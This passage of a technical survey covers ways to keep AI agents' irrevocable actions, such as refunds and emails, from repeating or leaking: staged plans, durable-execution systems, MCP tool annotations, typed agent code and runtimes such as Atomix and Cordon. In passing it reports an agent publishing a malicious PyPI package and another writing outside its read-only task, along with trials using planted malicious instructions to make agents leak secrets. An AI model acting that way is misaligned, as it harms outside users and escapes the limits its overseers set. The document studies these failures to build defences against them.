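| 5 | fails to update the order and starts again | pays £50 and emails the customer |
| 6 | reads the order, which still shows no refund | fails to update the order |
| 7 | pays £50 again and sends another email | repeats the update, which succeeds |
| 8 | updates the order | |

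With direct calls, the customer gets £100 and two emails. Reading the order again doesn't prevent the second payment, because the update that would have recorded the first one failed. The agent could have updated the order before paying, but if the bank had then declined the payment, the order would have shown a refund that the customer never received.

With staged calls, the customer gets £50 and one email. The agent finishes deciding before any staged call runs, so a repeated call sends the same request. The payment still needs its key because `runPlan` will repeat it if the program crashes after paying but before marking the payment as done.

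### When the email must quote a reference number

Suppose the email must also quote the reference number that the bank gives the payment. A programmer might try this:

```haskell
  ref <- stage (pay (customer o) amount)
  stage (email (customer o) ("Your refund's reference is " ++ ref))
```

The compiler rejects it, because `ref` is the placeholder `()` and the email needs text. As with the deferred flight booking, the reply comes too late, so the programmer has to cut the task into two transactions. If `runPlan` also saves the reply to each call, a later plan can look it up:

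```haskell
refundAndTell :: IO ()
refundAndTell = do
  runPlan "refund-42" (do
    o <- look (getOrder 42)
    stage (pay (customer o) (amountDue o)))
  runPlan "notify-42" (do
    o   <- look (getOrder 42)
    ref <- look (replyTo "refund-42" 1)
    stage (email (customer o) ("Your refund's reference is " ++ ref))
    stage (markRefunded 42))
```

Here `replyTo "refund-42" 1` is a query for the saved reply to the first call of the task `refund-42`.

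The program can now crash between the two transactions, which would leave the customer with the money but no refund recorded on the order and no email sent. An employee or another agent who looks at the order may then start a new refund under a different identifier, which the bank will treat as a separate payment. The programmer can make this less likely by staging an update that marks the order "refund pending" ahead of the payment, but the order will then stay pending until something starts the notification.

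The bank may also decline the payment or fail to reply, and then the program has no number to include in the notification. If the payment succeeds but the customer's email address no longer works, the program can't abort the refund. It can only resend the email, reach the customer some other way, or ask for the money back. The order may also have changed in the meantime, for instance because an employee paid the refund by hand.

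### Durable execution

A crash between the two transactions would be less dangerous if the system had a record that the notification was still to be sent. Durable-execution systems keep such a record by saving a program's progress so that it can continue after an interruption. Vanlightly (2025) describes how these systems separate a program's control flow, which must be deterministic, from its side effects, which must tolerate duplication. Temporal calls the two parts workflows and activities, and DBOS, a library that saves progress in a database, calls them workflows and steps.

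With DBOS's Python library, the refund could look like this:

```python
@DBOS.workflow()
def refund(order_id):
    order = read_order(order_id)
    reference = pay(order.customer, order.amount_due)
    send_email(order.customer, f"Your refund's reference is {reference}")
    mark_refunded(order_id)
```

The programmer marks each of the four functions called in the code as a step. Suppose the program crashes just after the system has recorded the payment's reference. A replay like Temporal's would then run the code from the beginning, but `read_order` and `pay` would return their recorded results instead of running again, and the code would continue to the email.

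A workflow can therefore use the reply to a payment, which a staged plan can't do. But it can't abandon its work without consequences, because it pays as soon as it reaches the payment step. It is more like a saga with a saved position than a transaction. A developer can combine the two designs by having a workflow run several staged plans in sequence.

The workflow code plays the part of an STM block. It may run many times, so it must not have effects of its own:

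| | Workflow code | Steps or activities |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | decisions, loops and calls to steps | payments, emails, file access and model calls |
| After a crash | runs again | reuse a recorded result, or run again if there is none |
| The programmer must make it | deterministic | safe to repeat |
| What the system checks | some causes and signs of non-determinism | not whether repetition is safe |

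### What the systems check

According to DBOS's *Workflows*, a workflow function that gets the same inputs and the same return values from its steps must call the same steps with the same inputs in the same order. DBOS raises an error if one execution of a workflow records different results for the same step. This check would not cover an email sent directly from the workflow function, because no step records it, and the recipient could get it again after every crash.

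Temporal compares more when it replays a workflow, matching each command the workflow issues against the event at the same place in the recorded history. If the code now starts a timer where it previously started an activity, Temporal reports an error. But it compares only an activity's type and identifier, not its arguments or result.

Suppose the workflow code converts the refund from dollars using the current exchange rate, which it wrongly looks up outside an activity. The first run pays £50. After a crash, the code runs again and computes £52 because the rate has changed. The activity is still called `pay`, so the system finds no mismatch and returns the reference of the £50 payment. If the email quotes the recomputed amount, the customer will read that £52 is on its way, although only £50 was paid.

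For Python programs, Temporal also supplies a sandbox that blocks many library calls known to be non-deterministic, such as reading the clock. According to its documentation, the sandbox is "not completely isolated", and a programmer can switch it off for a block of code, a workflow or a whole worker (the program that runs the code). For Go, Temporal built a tool that checks source code and finds most but not all sources of non-determinism.

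Some agent software can't run inside the sandbox. The project deepagent-temporal, which runs LangGraph agents on Temporal, requires its users to turn the sandbox off because LangGraph loads modules the sandbox forbids, according to the project's note *Sandbox Tradeoffs*. Users must then follow the rule themselves, as Haskell programmers do when they use `unsafeIOToSTM`.

### Why a step can still run twice

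Like the outbox relay, a step can fail after causing an effect but before recording it. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker that completes a payment and crashes just before reporting it, so the system runs the activity again. The system can't detect a crash directly, so it retries after a time limit. If the worker was only slow, it may still be making the payment when the next attempt begins.

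Temporal guarantees that an activity with retries will be "observed as completed exactly once", although it may execute several times. The guarantee applies to the workflow's history, so the workflow would receive one reference number even if the bank had made two payments.

The remedy is again an idempotency key. Temporal recommends building the key from the identifiers of the workflow run and the activity, which stay the same across retries. It also recommends keeping activities small. If one activity makes a payment and then sends an email, a retry after the email fails will repeat the payment. Splitting the two steps into separate activities prevents this but lengthens the recorded history.

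DBOS's *Steps* gives the same reason why steps may repeat but makes an exception for database writes, which can commit exactly once if the write and its record share a transaction. In the refund example, this exception could cover the order update if the order is in the same database as the record, but not the payment or the email.

DBOS's *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents* says that a durable refund process can resume with "no duplicate refunds". In its sample agent, approving a refund only changes the order's status in a database. If the agent also called a payment service, preventing duplicate refunds would depend on that service ignoring repeated requests. The sample agent already emails a manager for approval of large refunds, and a crash at the wrong moment could send that email twice.

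The durable-execution library from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lets programmers choose whether an interrupted step risks being repeated or left undone. By default, the library reruns the step. In the other mode, it records that the step is starting before running it, and after an interruption it raises an error instead of running the step again. The programmer must also turn off ordinary retries, which would still repeat the step. If the step issues a refund, the customer then gets at most one from it, but after an interruption someone has to check whether the refund was issued.

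### Tools that can do anything

The types protect a refund plan only if the developer has correctly decided which tools are queries. `getOrder` is a query and `pay` is a call, but a shell tool could be either because it runs any command the agent writes. The command `ls` lists files, `rm` deletes them, and `curl` can send an instruction to a bank.

If the developer treats every shell command as a call, a plan can't use the command's output, which is usually the reason for running it. Treating them all as queries lets the agent do anything through the shell, so the types no longer protect against irrevocable actions. A browser tool has the same problem, because a click may open a page or place an order.

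A developer can replace the shell with narrower tools, such as one that only lists files. Chen's runtime similarly rejects tools whose resources or effects can't be described, or records their use as a violation. The developer can also run the shell on a disposable copy of the files with no network access, and stage the step that copies the results back.

The disposable copy has to be isolated. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was told it was in an offline simulation. A configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python package repository, affecting outside users. In another case from the paper, a coding agent assigned a read-only review of some changes generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the project. The project's own files were unchanged,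 so checking only those files would have missed the image.

### Hints from a tool's author

An agent may have hundreds of tools from different suppliers, too many for its developer to classify by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to agents, lets a tool's author attach four descriptions. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists them with their defaults:

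| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool only reads | false |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may make destructive changes | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool reaches outside its local environment | true |

If a tool has no annotations, an agent's software should by default assume that the tool may destroy something, that repeating a call is unsafe, and that its effects may reach the outside world.

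If the plan's types were generated from these annotations, with read-only tools as queries and all others as calls, the compiler would be checking plans against unverified claims. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* warns that the annotations may not describe a tool's behaviour faithfully, and that software should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. If an author marks a payment tool as read-only, by mistake or on purpose, `look` will accept it and every rerun of the plan will make the payment again.

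Even honest annotations can't identify irrevocable calls, because none of the four means "irrevocable". Sending an email destroys nothing, so a developer could reasonably mark an email tool as non-destructive, but nobody can recall the email. Deleting a file is destructive but may be easy to reverse from a backup. The annotations also apply to a whole tool rather than a single call, so a shell tool gets the same value for `ls` and `rm`. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) reports that the protocol's community has made five separate proposals for new annotations.

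### Agents that write typed code

If an agent writes programs instead of making one tool call at a time, a compiler can check each program before it runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents write Scala 3 with an experimental feature called capture checking. A program can affect a file or a network only if it holds a value called a capability, and a function's type lists the capabilities it may use. A function of type `String -> Int` uses none, so it can't write to a file or send anything. Haskell separates `IO` from everything else, but capture checking can also distinguish permission to read one folder from permission to use the network.

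The main test was whether agents would leak secrets. Odersky and colleagues wrapped secret data in a type that could be processed only by functions without capabilities, then ran 131 trials on each of two models, most of them containing planted malicious instructions. Neither model leaked anything when the data was wrapped. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%.

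Writing typed code did not make the agents perform much worse. On simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On software repairs, the score of the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. In the customer-service tests, no more than 7.9% of any model's programs needed correcting before they would compile.

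*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, had less encouraging results. It describes a system in which a running program requests code from a model, compiles it in the context of the surrounding program, and runs it only if the whole piece passes. On 392 customer-service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with this system and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls, a gap of 14 points that the paper calls "on par". In the shop tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the code the model wrote. In one group of tasks, it rejected 89% of the code from a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

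Checking a whole piece of code before running any of it prevents leftover effects from errors the compiler can find. In an example from *LACUNA*, a model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects all of it, so the balance stays at 100. If the error were found only at run time, the balance would already have changed. The check can't prevent effects left by other errors. If code compiles, pays a refund and then fails to reach the mail server, the refund has already been paid, and running the code again may pay it twice.

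Both systems also have the shell problem. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that their static guarantee doesn't cover outside commands an agent starts, and they recommend allowing only specific safe ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend a stricter mode of Scala that forbids agent code from starting outside programs directly.

ETAS, the language that Tan and colleagues designed, is closest to the staged plan. A program requests an operation, and separate code decides what the request does. The same refund program could run against a real bank or in a dry run that pays nobody. The compiler keeps a summary of the requests even when a dry run intercepts them, so it can apply the same rules to both versions. For a program that edits code, one such rule is:

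```text
spec ApprovedApply = Approval.request >> Repo.apply;
```

The rule requires the program to request approval before its first request to change the files. It covers only the order of requests, so the program must separately check whether approval was granted.

The tests of these rules were small. The compiler accepted two correct programs and rejected four faulty ones, including one that changed files without asking for approval. In ten scripted runs of a coding agent, every request went to the right place.

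None of the three projects tested what happens when an agent re-executes a payment. The types record which effects a program may have and, in ETAS, in what order, but a program with permission to pay may pay more than once. The approval rule constrains only the first change, so a similar rule for refunds would accept a program that asked for approval once and paid twice. Even a rule allowing only one payment would not be enough if the agent crashed and restarted without its old record. Tan and colleagues' proof that programs obey such rules covers an execution that starts with an empty record, so the count of payments would restart too.

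## Agent runtimes that hold tool calls until commit

A runtime can separate irrevocable calls from the rest of an agent's work without relying on types. It intercepts each tool call and either makes it immediately or holds it until the transaction commits. Such runtimes are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and state between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

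Atomix, a Python library of about 2,000 lines by Mohammadi and colleagues, combines deferral and compensation, as xCalls does for system calls. Every tool call goes through an adapter, a short piece of code that a developer writes for each tool. The adapter names the resources the call touches, supplies an idempotency key, and puts the call's effect in one of three main classes:

| Class | Example | When the agent makes the call | At commit | On abort |
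|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | refundable hotel booking | perform it and return the real reply | accept the effect as final | perform a cancelling call |
| Bufferable | write to a local file | hold it and report it as staged | perform it | discard it |
| Irreversible | email or bank transfer | hold it and report it as queued | perform it | discard it |

In the paper's example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, then emails the traveller a confirmation. The reservations go through immediately so that the agent has real booking references, but Atomix holds the email until commit. If one of the bookings fails, Atomix cancels the others, starting with the most recent, and discards the email.

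The reversible class works like the writers in xCalls, and the two held classes work like its producers. Atomix has no irrevocable mode for calls that neither method suits, such as the one that buys the non-refundable ticket in the earlier example.

An optional fourth class covers calls to services that ignore repeat requests with the same idempotency key, as some payment services do. Atomix makes these calls immediately and doesn't require a cancelling call. The key prevents only duplicate charges, so a developer who doesn't want an aborted attempt to leave a charge should put the payment in the irreversible class.

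### Sealing and the order of commits

An STM transaction is complete when it reaches the end of its code block. An agent's work has no fixed end, because the model may always make another call. In Atomix, the orchestrator (the software that runs the agent) therefore has to seal the transaction once none of its calls are running. Sealing fixes the list of resources the transaction has read or changed. Atomix aborts the transaction if a tool call would add to the list afterwards.

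A sealed transaction may still have to wait. Atomix gives each transaction T a number e(T) that marks its place in the order, and keeps another number, the frontier, for each resource. The orchestrator may raise the frontier of resource r to e only when every transaction with a number below e that touches r has committed or aborted. T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

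Suppose transaction 5 is cancelling a customer's order while transaction 7 changes the delivery address on the same order and queues an email about the new address. Both have read version 3 of the order. Transaction 7 finishes first but must wait, because transaction 5 might still affect the order. Transaction 5 then commits, which raises the order's version to 4, and the orchestrator raises the frontier to 7. Before committing transaction 7, Atomix compares versions, finds that the order has changed, and aborts the transaction. It undoes the address change, discards the email and runs the transaction again. On the second run, the agent finds that the order has been cancelled.

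Comparing versions is another form of STM's validation, but the waiting is new. It prevents emails from going out about an order that an earlier transaction is still changing. Transactions on other orders don't wait.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four agents making conflicting changes to the same orders. Without coordination, each run committed about five conflicting changes. With Atomix, there were none in 100 runs. Locking each whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but caused an average wait of 112 milliseconds. In another test, 64 agents worked on unrelated orders. A single frontier for everything made each task wait 2.4 seconds on average, while separate frontiers caused no waiting. The token that irrevocable STM transactions share causes similar delays to the single frontier.

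The rule works only if the orchestrator raises the frontiers correctly. When the researchers deliberately raised them too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order, and when they never raised them, all 200 trials stalled.

### Emails that should not go out

To test whether Atomix suppresses irrevocable calls, Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which an agent tried to send a message and the transaction then aborted. The aborts had five causes, with 100 trials each. The table shows how many messages went out anyway:

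| Design | Tool failure | Losing plan | Stale read | Veto before commit | Timeout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock, log and rollback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Atomix, message misclassified | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Compensation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
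| No transactions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |

Without transactions, the leak rate was 100%, because every message was sent as soon as the agent made the call. With compensation, the rate was 80%, because a later action can't recall a sent email. Compensation leaked nothing when a final check vetoed the transaction, presumably because that check ran before the send.

Checkpoint replay restores the agent's saved state and runs the work again. It leaked 40%, all after tool failures and timeouts, because the retries resent messages to the outside world. Atomix leaked 0% when the adapter classified the message correctly, but 60% when the adapter put it in the wrong class, because Atomix then treated it as a call it didn't need to hold.

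Atomix's score of 0% follows almost directly from its design, since an abort discards the message before it is sent. The test confirms that the program follows its rules. It counted only messages that the adapter had classified before they were sent. If a service acts before the adapter records the call, Atomix can only report the leftover effect. In another 500 trials, the message was supposed to go out, and every design delivered all 500.

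Two simpler designs also scored 0% because the researchers had set them up specifically to handle email. In try-confirm-cancel, each tool has separate operations to reserve an action, confirm it and cancel it. The other design combines a lock and a log of pending actions with an explicit rule for holding the email. In a separate test of parallel plans, the researchers set up try-confirm-cancel only for database changes, and every losing plan sent its email.

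Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix's advantage is the smaller amount of code per tool. An Atomix adapter takes about 17 lines, compared with 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the lock-and-log design. The shared code is longer, though, at 500 lines against 115 and 168. For n tools, the totals are:

- Atomix: 500 + 17n
- Try-confirm-cancel: 115 + 50n
- Lock, log and rollback: 168 + 30n

Atomix needs less code than try-confirm-cancel when there are at least 12 tools, but less than the lock-and-log design only when there are at least 26. For the prototype's 20 adapters, the lock-and-log design would be slightly shorter, at 768 lines against 840 for Atomix. The comparison is more favourable to Atomix if developers install it as a finished library, because they don't have to write the shared code.

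### Recovery from injected faults

A second test measured whether agents could finish their tasks when tools failed. Mohammadi and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. The test software injected faults into tool calls at random. A fault could stop the call, lose the reply after the call had taken effect, make the call time out, deliver the call twice, or make a cancellation fail.

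A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without leaving duplicates or uncancelled effects. Studies of how agents recover from failure often score only task completion, so that a duplicate costs nothing, as *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* points out. The clean success rates were:

| Design | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% of calls (30 tasks) | 30% of calls (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
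| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Six other designs | 50–60% | 23–40% | 0–7% |

Atomix did better with some faults than with none, which shows how much chance affects samples this small. At the 30% fault rate, it succeeded on 17 of 30 tasks and checkpoint replay on 16. In a larger comparison at the 10% rate, Atomix succeeded in 67 of 114 runs and checkpoint replay in 61, a difference that could easily be chance.

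Atomix's lead over the other six designs is too large to be chance, and it came mainly from handling lost replies. When every fault was a lost reply, at a rate of 10%, Atomix succeeded in 63% of runs, checkpoint replay in 57% and the others in 20–43%. With only duplicate deliveries, all the designs succeeded in 53–73% of runs, and the agent without transactions scored highest.

The researchers chose the fault rates to stress the designs, not to match real services. They estimate about three faults per task at a rate of 12%, which implies seven or eight at 30%. They also made the faults independent, whereas real outages often cause several failures in a row. When they grouped faults in threes, at an average rate of about 12%, Atomix succeeded in 67% of runs and the agent without transactions in 60%. With independent faults at 10%, that agent had succeeded in only 27% of runs, so Atomix's large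 advantage depends partly on the faults being independent.

The gap was also narrower on two other benchmarks, one for using websites and one for operating a desktop computer. At the 30% fault rate, Atomix scored 57% on the website benchmark and 37% on the desktop one. Checkpoint replay scored 53% and 37%, and the lock-and-log design, which had scored 3% on τ-bench, scored 48% and 32%. The researchers built their own versions of the methods they compared with Atomix, so the results don't measure products such as Temporal or LangGraph.

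In a further, combined test, four agents made conflicting changes to two orders and then sent irrevocable confirmations. At a 30% fault rate, Atomix completed 65% of runs without conflicts, leaks or duplicates, compared with 25% for checkpoint replay. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute checkpoint replay's low score to repeated confirmations. But Atomix also fell to 25% when they turned off its check for stale reads, so conflicting changes to the orders may explain much of the difference. Three other designs scored 62–63%, too close to Atomix's score to distinguish them from it.

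### Where the guarantee ends

Atomix controls only the calls that go through its adapters. If an agent can also run shell commands that bypass the adapters, it can send an email that Atomix doesn't hold until commit.

The adapters must also be accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced one kind of mistake at a time and ran 200 trials of each:

| Mistake in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
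| lists too many resources | no errors, but less work can run at once |
| lists too few resources | 66 violations of the workflow's rules |
| gives the wrong effect class | 17 irreversible effects leaked |
| has no cancelling call | 35 effects leaked, with an alert |

Only the first mistake is safe. MCP's annotations don't identify irrevocable calls, so a developer still has to classify each tool by hand.

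Even with perfect adapters, a transaction with two held actions can commit only one of them. Suppose it holds a bank transfer and an email. At commit, Atomix makes the transfer, but the mail server keeps rejecting the email. The transaction can no longer abort, because the transfer has gone through. Atomix retries the email a limited number of times, then stops and records which action succeeded and which failed. Preventing a partial commit would take two-phase commit or a similar protocol, which ordinary mail servers don't support.

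If a cancelling call also fails, Atomix marks the effect as unresolved so that a person can deal with it. When the researchers made 30% of cancellations fail, Atomix labelled the outcome correctly in all 600 trials. With labelling turned off, it reported 36 of 600 transactions as clean although they had left effects behind.

The prototype runs in one process, and only small unit tests have checked its protection against duplicate effects after a crash. The tests stopped the process at four points, 50 times each. No effect happened twice, but an effect never happened if the process stopped before performing it.

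Atomix leaves it to developers to check whether an action makes sense, so it committed all 22 invalid actions in one test. It committed none when the researchers added their own check before the commit.

### Checking where information came from

In Chen's system, Cordon, the commit depends on a check of the whole task. Cordon applies file changes to a shadow copy and holds outside actions in an outbox. It also keeps a graph of which results the agent used to produce later ones. In the earlier access-key example, the graph links the log to the agent's summary and the summary to the waiting chat message. This lets Cordon block the message because it derives from a secret, even if the message no longer contains the key.

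Chen tested Cordon on 45 workflows, one for each combination of nine existing kinds of defence and five kinds of risk, such as sending out a secret or deleting many files. An unprotected agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried out the forbidden action in all 45. Imitations of the existing defences prevented it in 14 cases, missed it in 26 and detected it only afterwards in 5. Cordon stopped it in all 45.

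In one workflow, the agent was investigating a checkout problem and ran a helper command that looked routine but also changed the computer's settings for remote logins. Nothing in the request revealed this. Because Cordon ran the command against the shadow copy, the change appeared there, and Cordon blocked it before it reached the real settings.

The same team designed the workflows and the rules they tested, which makes the perfect score weaker evidence. A system that blocked everything would also have scored 45 out of 45, so the results on harmless tasks matter too. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it scored 100% both ways. Cordon therefore doesn't seem to obstruct ordinary work, although the mean time for the 45 workflows rose from 26 to 31 seconds when a person approved every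 risky action.

Cordon also undid file changes more reliably than Git, the version-control program. Chen scripted five kinds of failed step and ran 15 trials. Cordon restored the files in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, partly because it ignores files it isn't tracking, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials but did not restore changed file permissions.

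These tests didn't count duplicate effects. If Cordon crashes after sending an outside action, its rule is to resend the action only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it records the case for audit or compensation. Cordon risks a missing email to avoid a duplicate, whereas an outbox relay usually makes the opposite choice.

### Committing on confidence

Sun and colleagues built a data analysis agent that commits after much smaller units of work. Each transaction is one cycle of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. The cycle commits only if the code runs without errors, a language model's review finds no serious problem, and the code appears to be based on what the agent found in the data.

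To test this last condition, a small second model calculates how likely it would be to write the same code. For code of n tokens (words or parts of words) with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its confidence is

C = exp((log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

The system calculates C with and without the agent's findings in view. If the two values are too close, the findings made little difference to the code, so the agent may have been guessing. The system then discards the attempt and lets the agent try again, up to twice per cycle.

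On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5. Anthropic's Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 64.0% with the same model. With GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. More relevant to re-execution, the agent's score on one of the benchmark's six subject areas fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the researchers let failed attempts keep their file changes and stay in the agent's memory. Discarding failed attempts can therefore improve an agent's answers even when those attempts took no irrevocable actions.

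The tasks involved no emails or payments, so they don't show whether the method is safe for either. The system checks each attempt at the end of the cycle, after the code has run, so an email the code sent directly would go out before the system could reject the attempt.

### Undo, sagas and speculation

Earlier agent projects each adapted an older technique. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) relied mainly on compensation. Its runtime lets the agent act first and the user decide afterwards whether to keep the result. For a call to an outside service, a language model can write the call that cancels it, or a developer can supply one in advance. The model may get this wrong, for example by deleting the wrong number of messages when undoing a single chat message. For databases and files, the runtime can use ordinary rollback and Git instead.

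Patil and colleagues handle actions that nobody can undo by limiting what the agent may do, for instance by letting it read email but not send it. This amounts to banning such actions for the whole task, not just for the part that may run again.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. Its travel-booking design records booking references and cancellation policies outside the model's context, so a cancellation doesn't depend on those details staying in the context. The experiments used scheduling puzzles, such as getting a family home in time for Thanksgiving dinner, to test whether models kept track of constraints when plans changed. They didn't test whether real cancellations worked.

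*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique from processors, which save time by starting instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed. While an agent waits for a slow reply, a faster model predicts the reply, and the system starts the next call using that prediction. If the prediction is right, the result is ready sooner; otherwise, the system ignores the result and carries on as usual. In tests on chess, online shopping and web searches, the system predicted up to 55% of next actions correctly and cut waiting time by up to 20%.

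A wrong guess is an attempt that never commits, so the system may start a call early only if the call has no visible outside effect or the system can reverse that effect. Ye and colleagues count a refund as a reversal. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a stricter system, which runs a call early only if its effects can be contained in a sandbox that can revert changes to files and programs.
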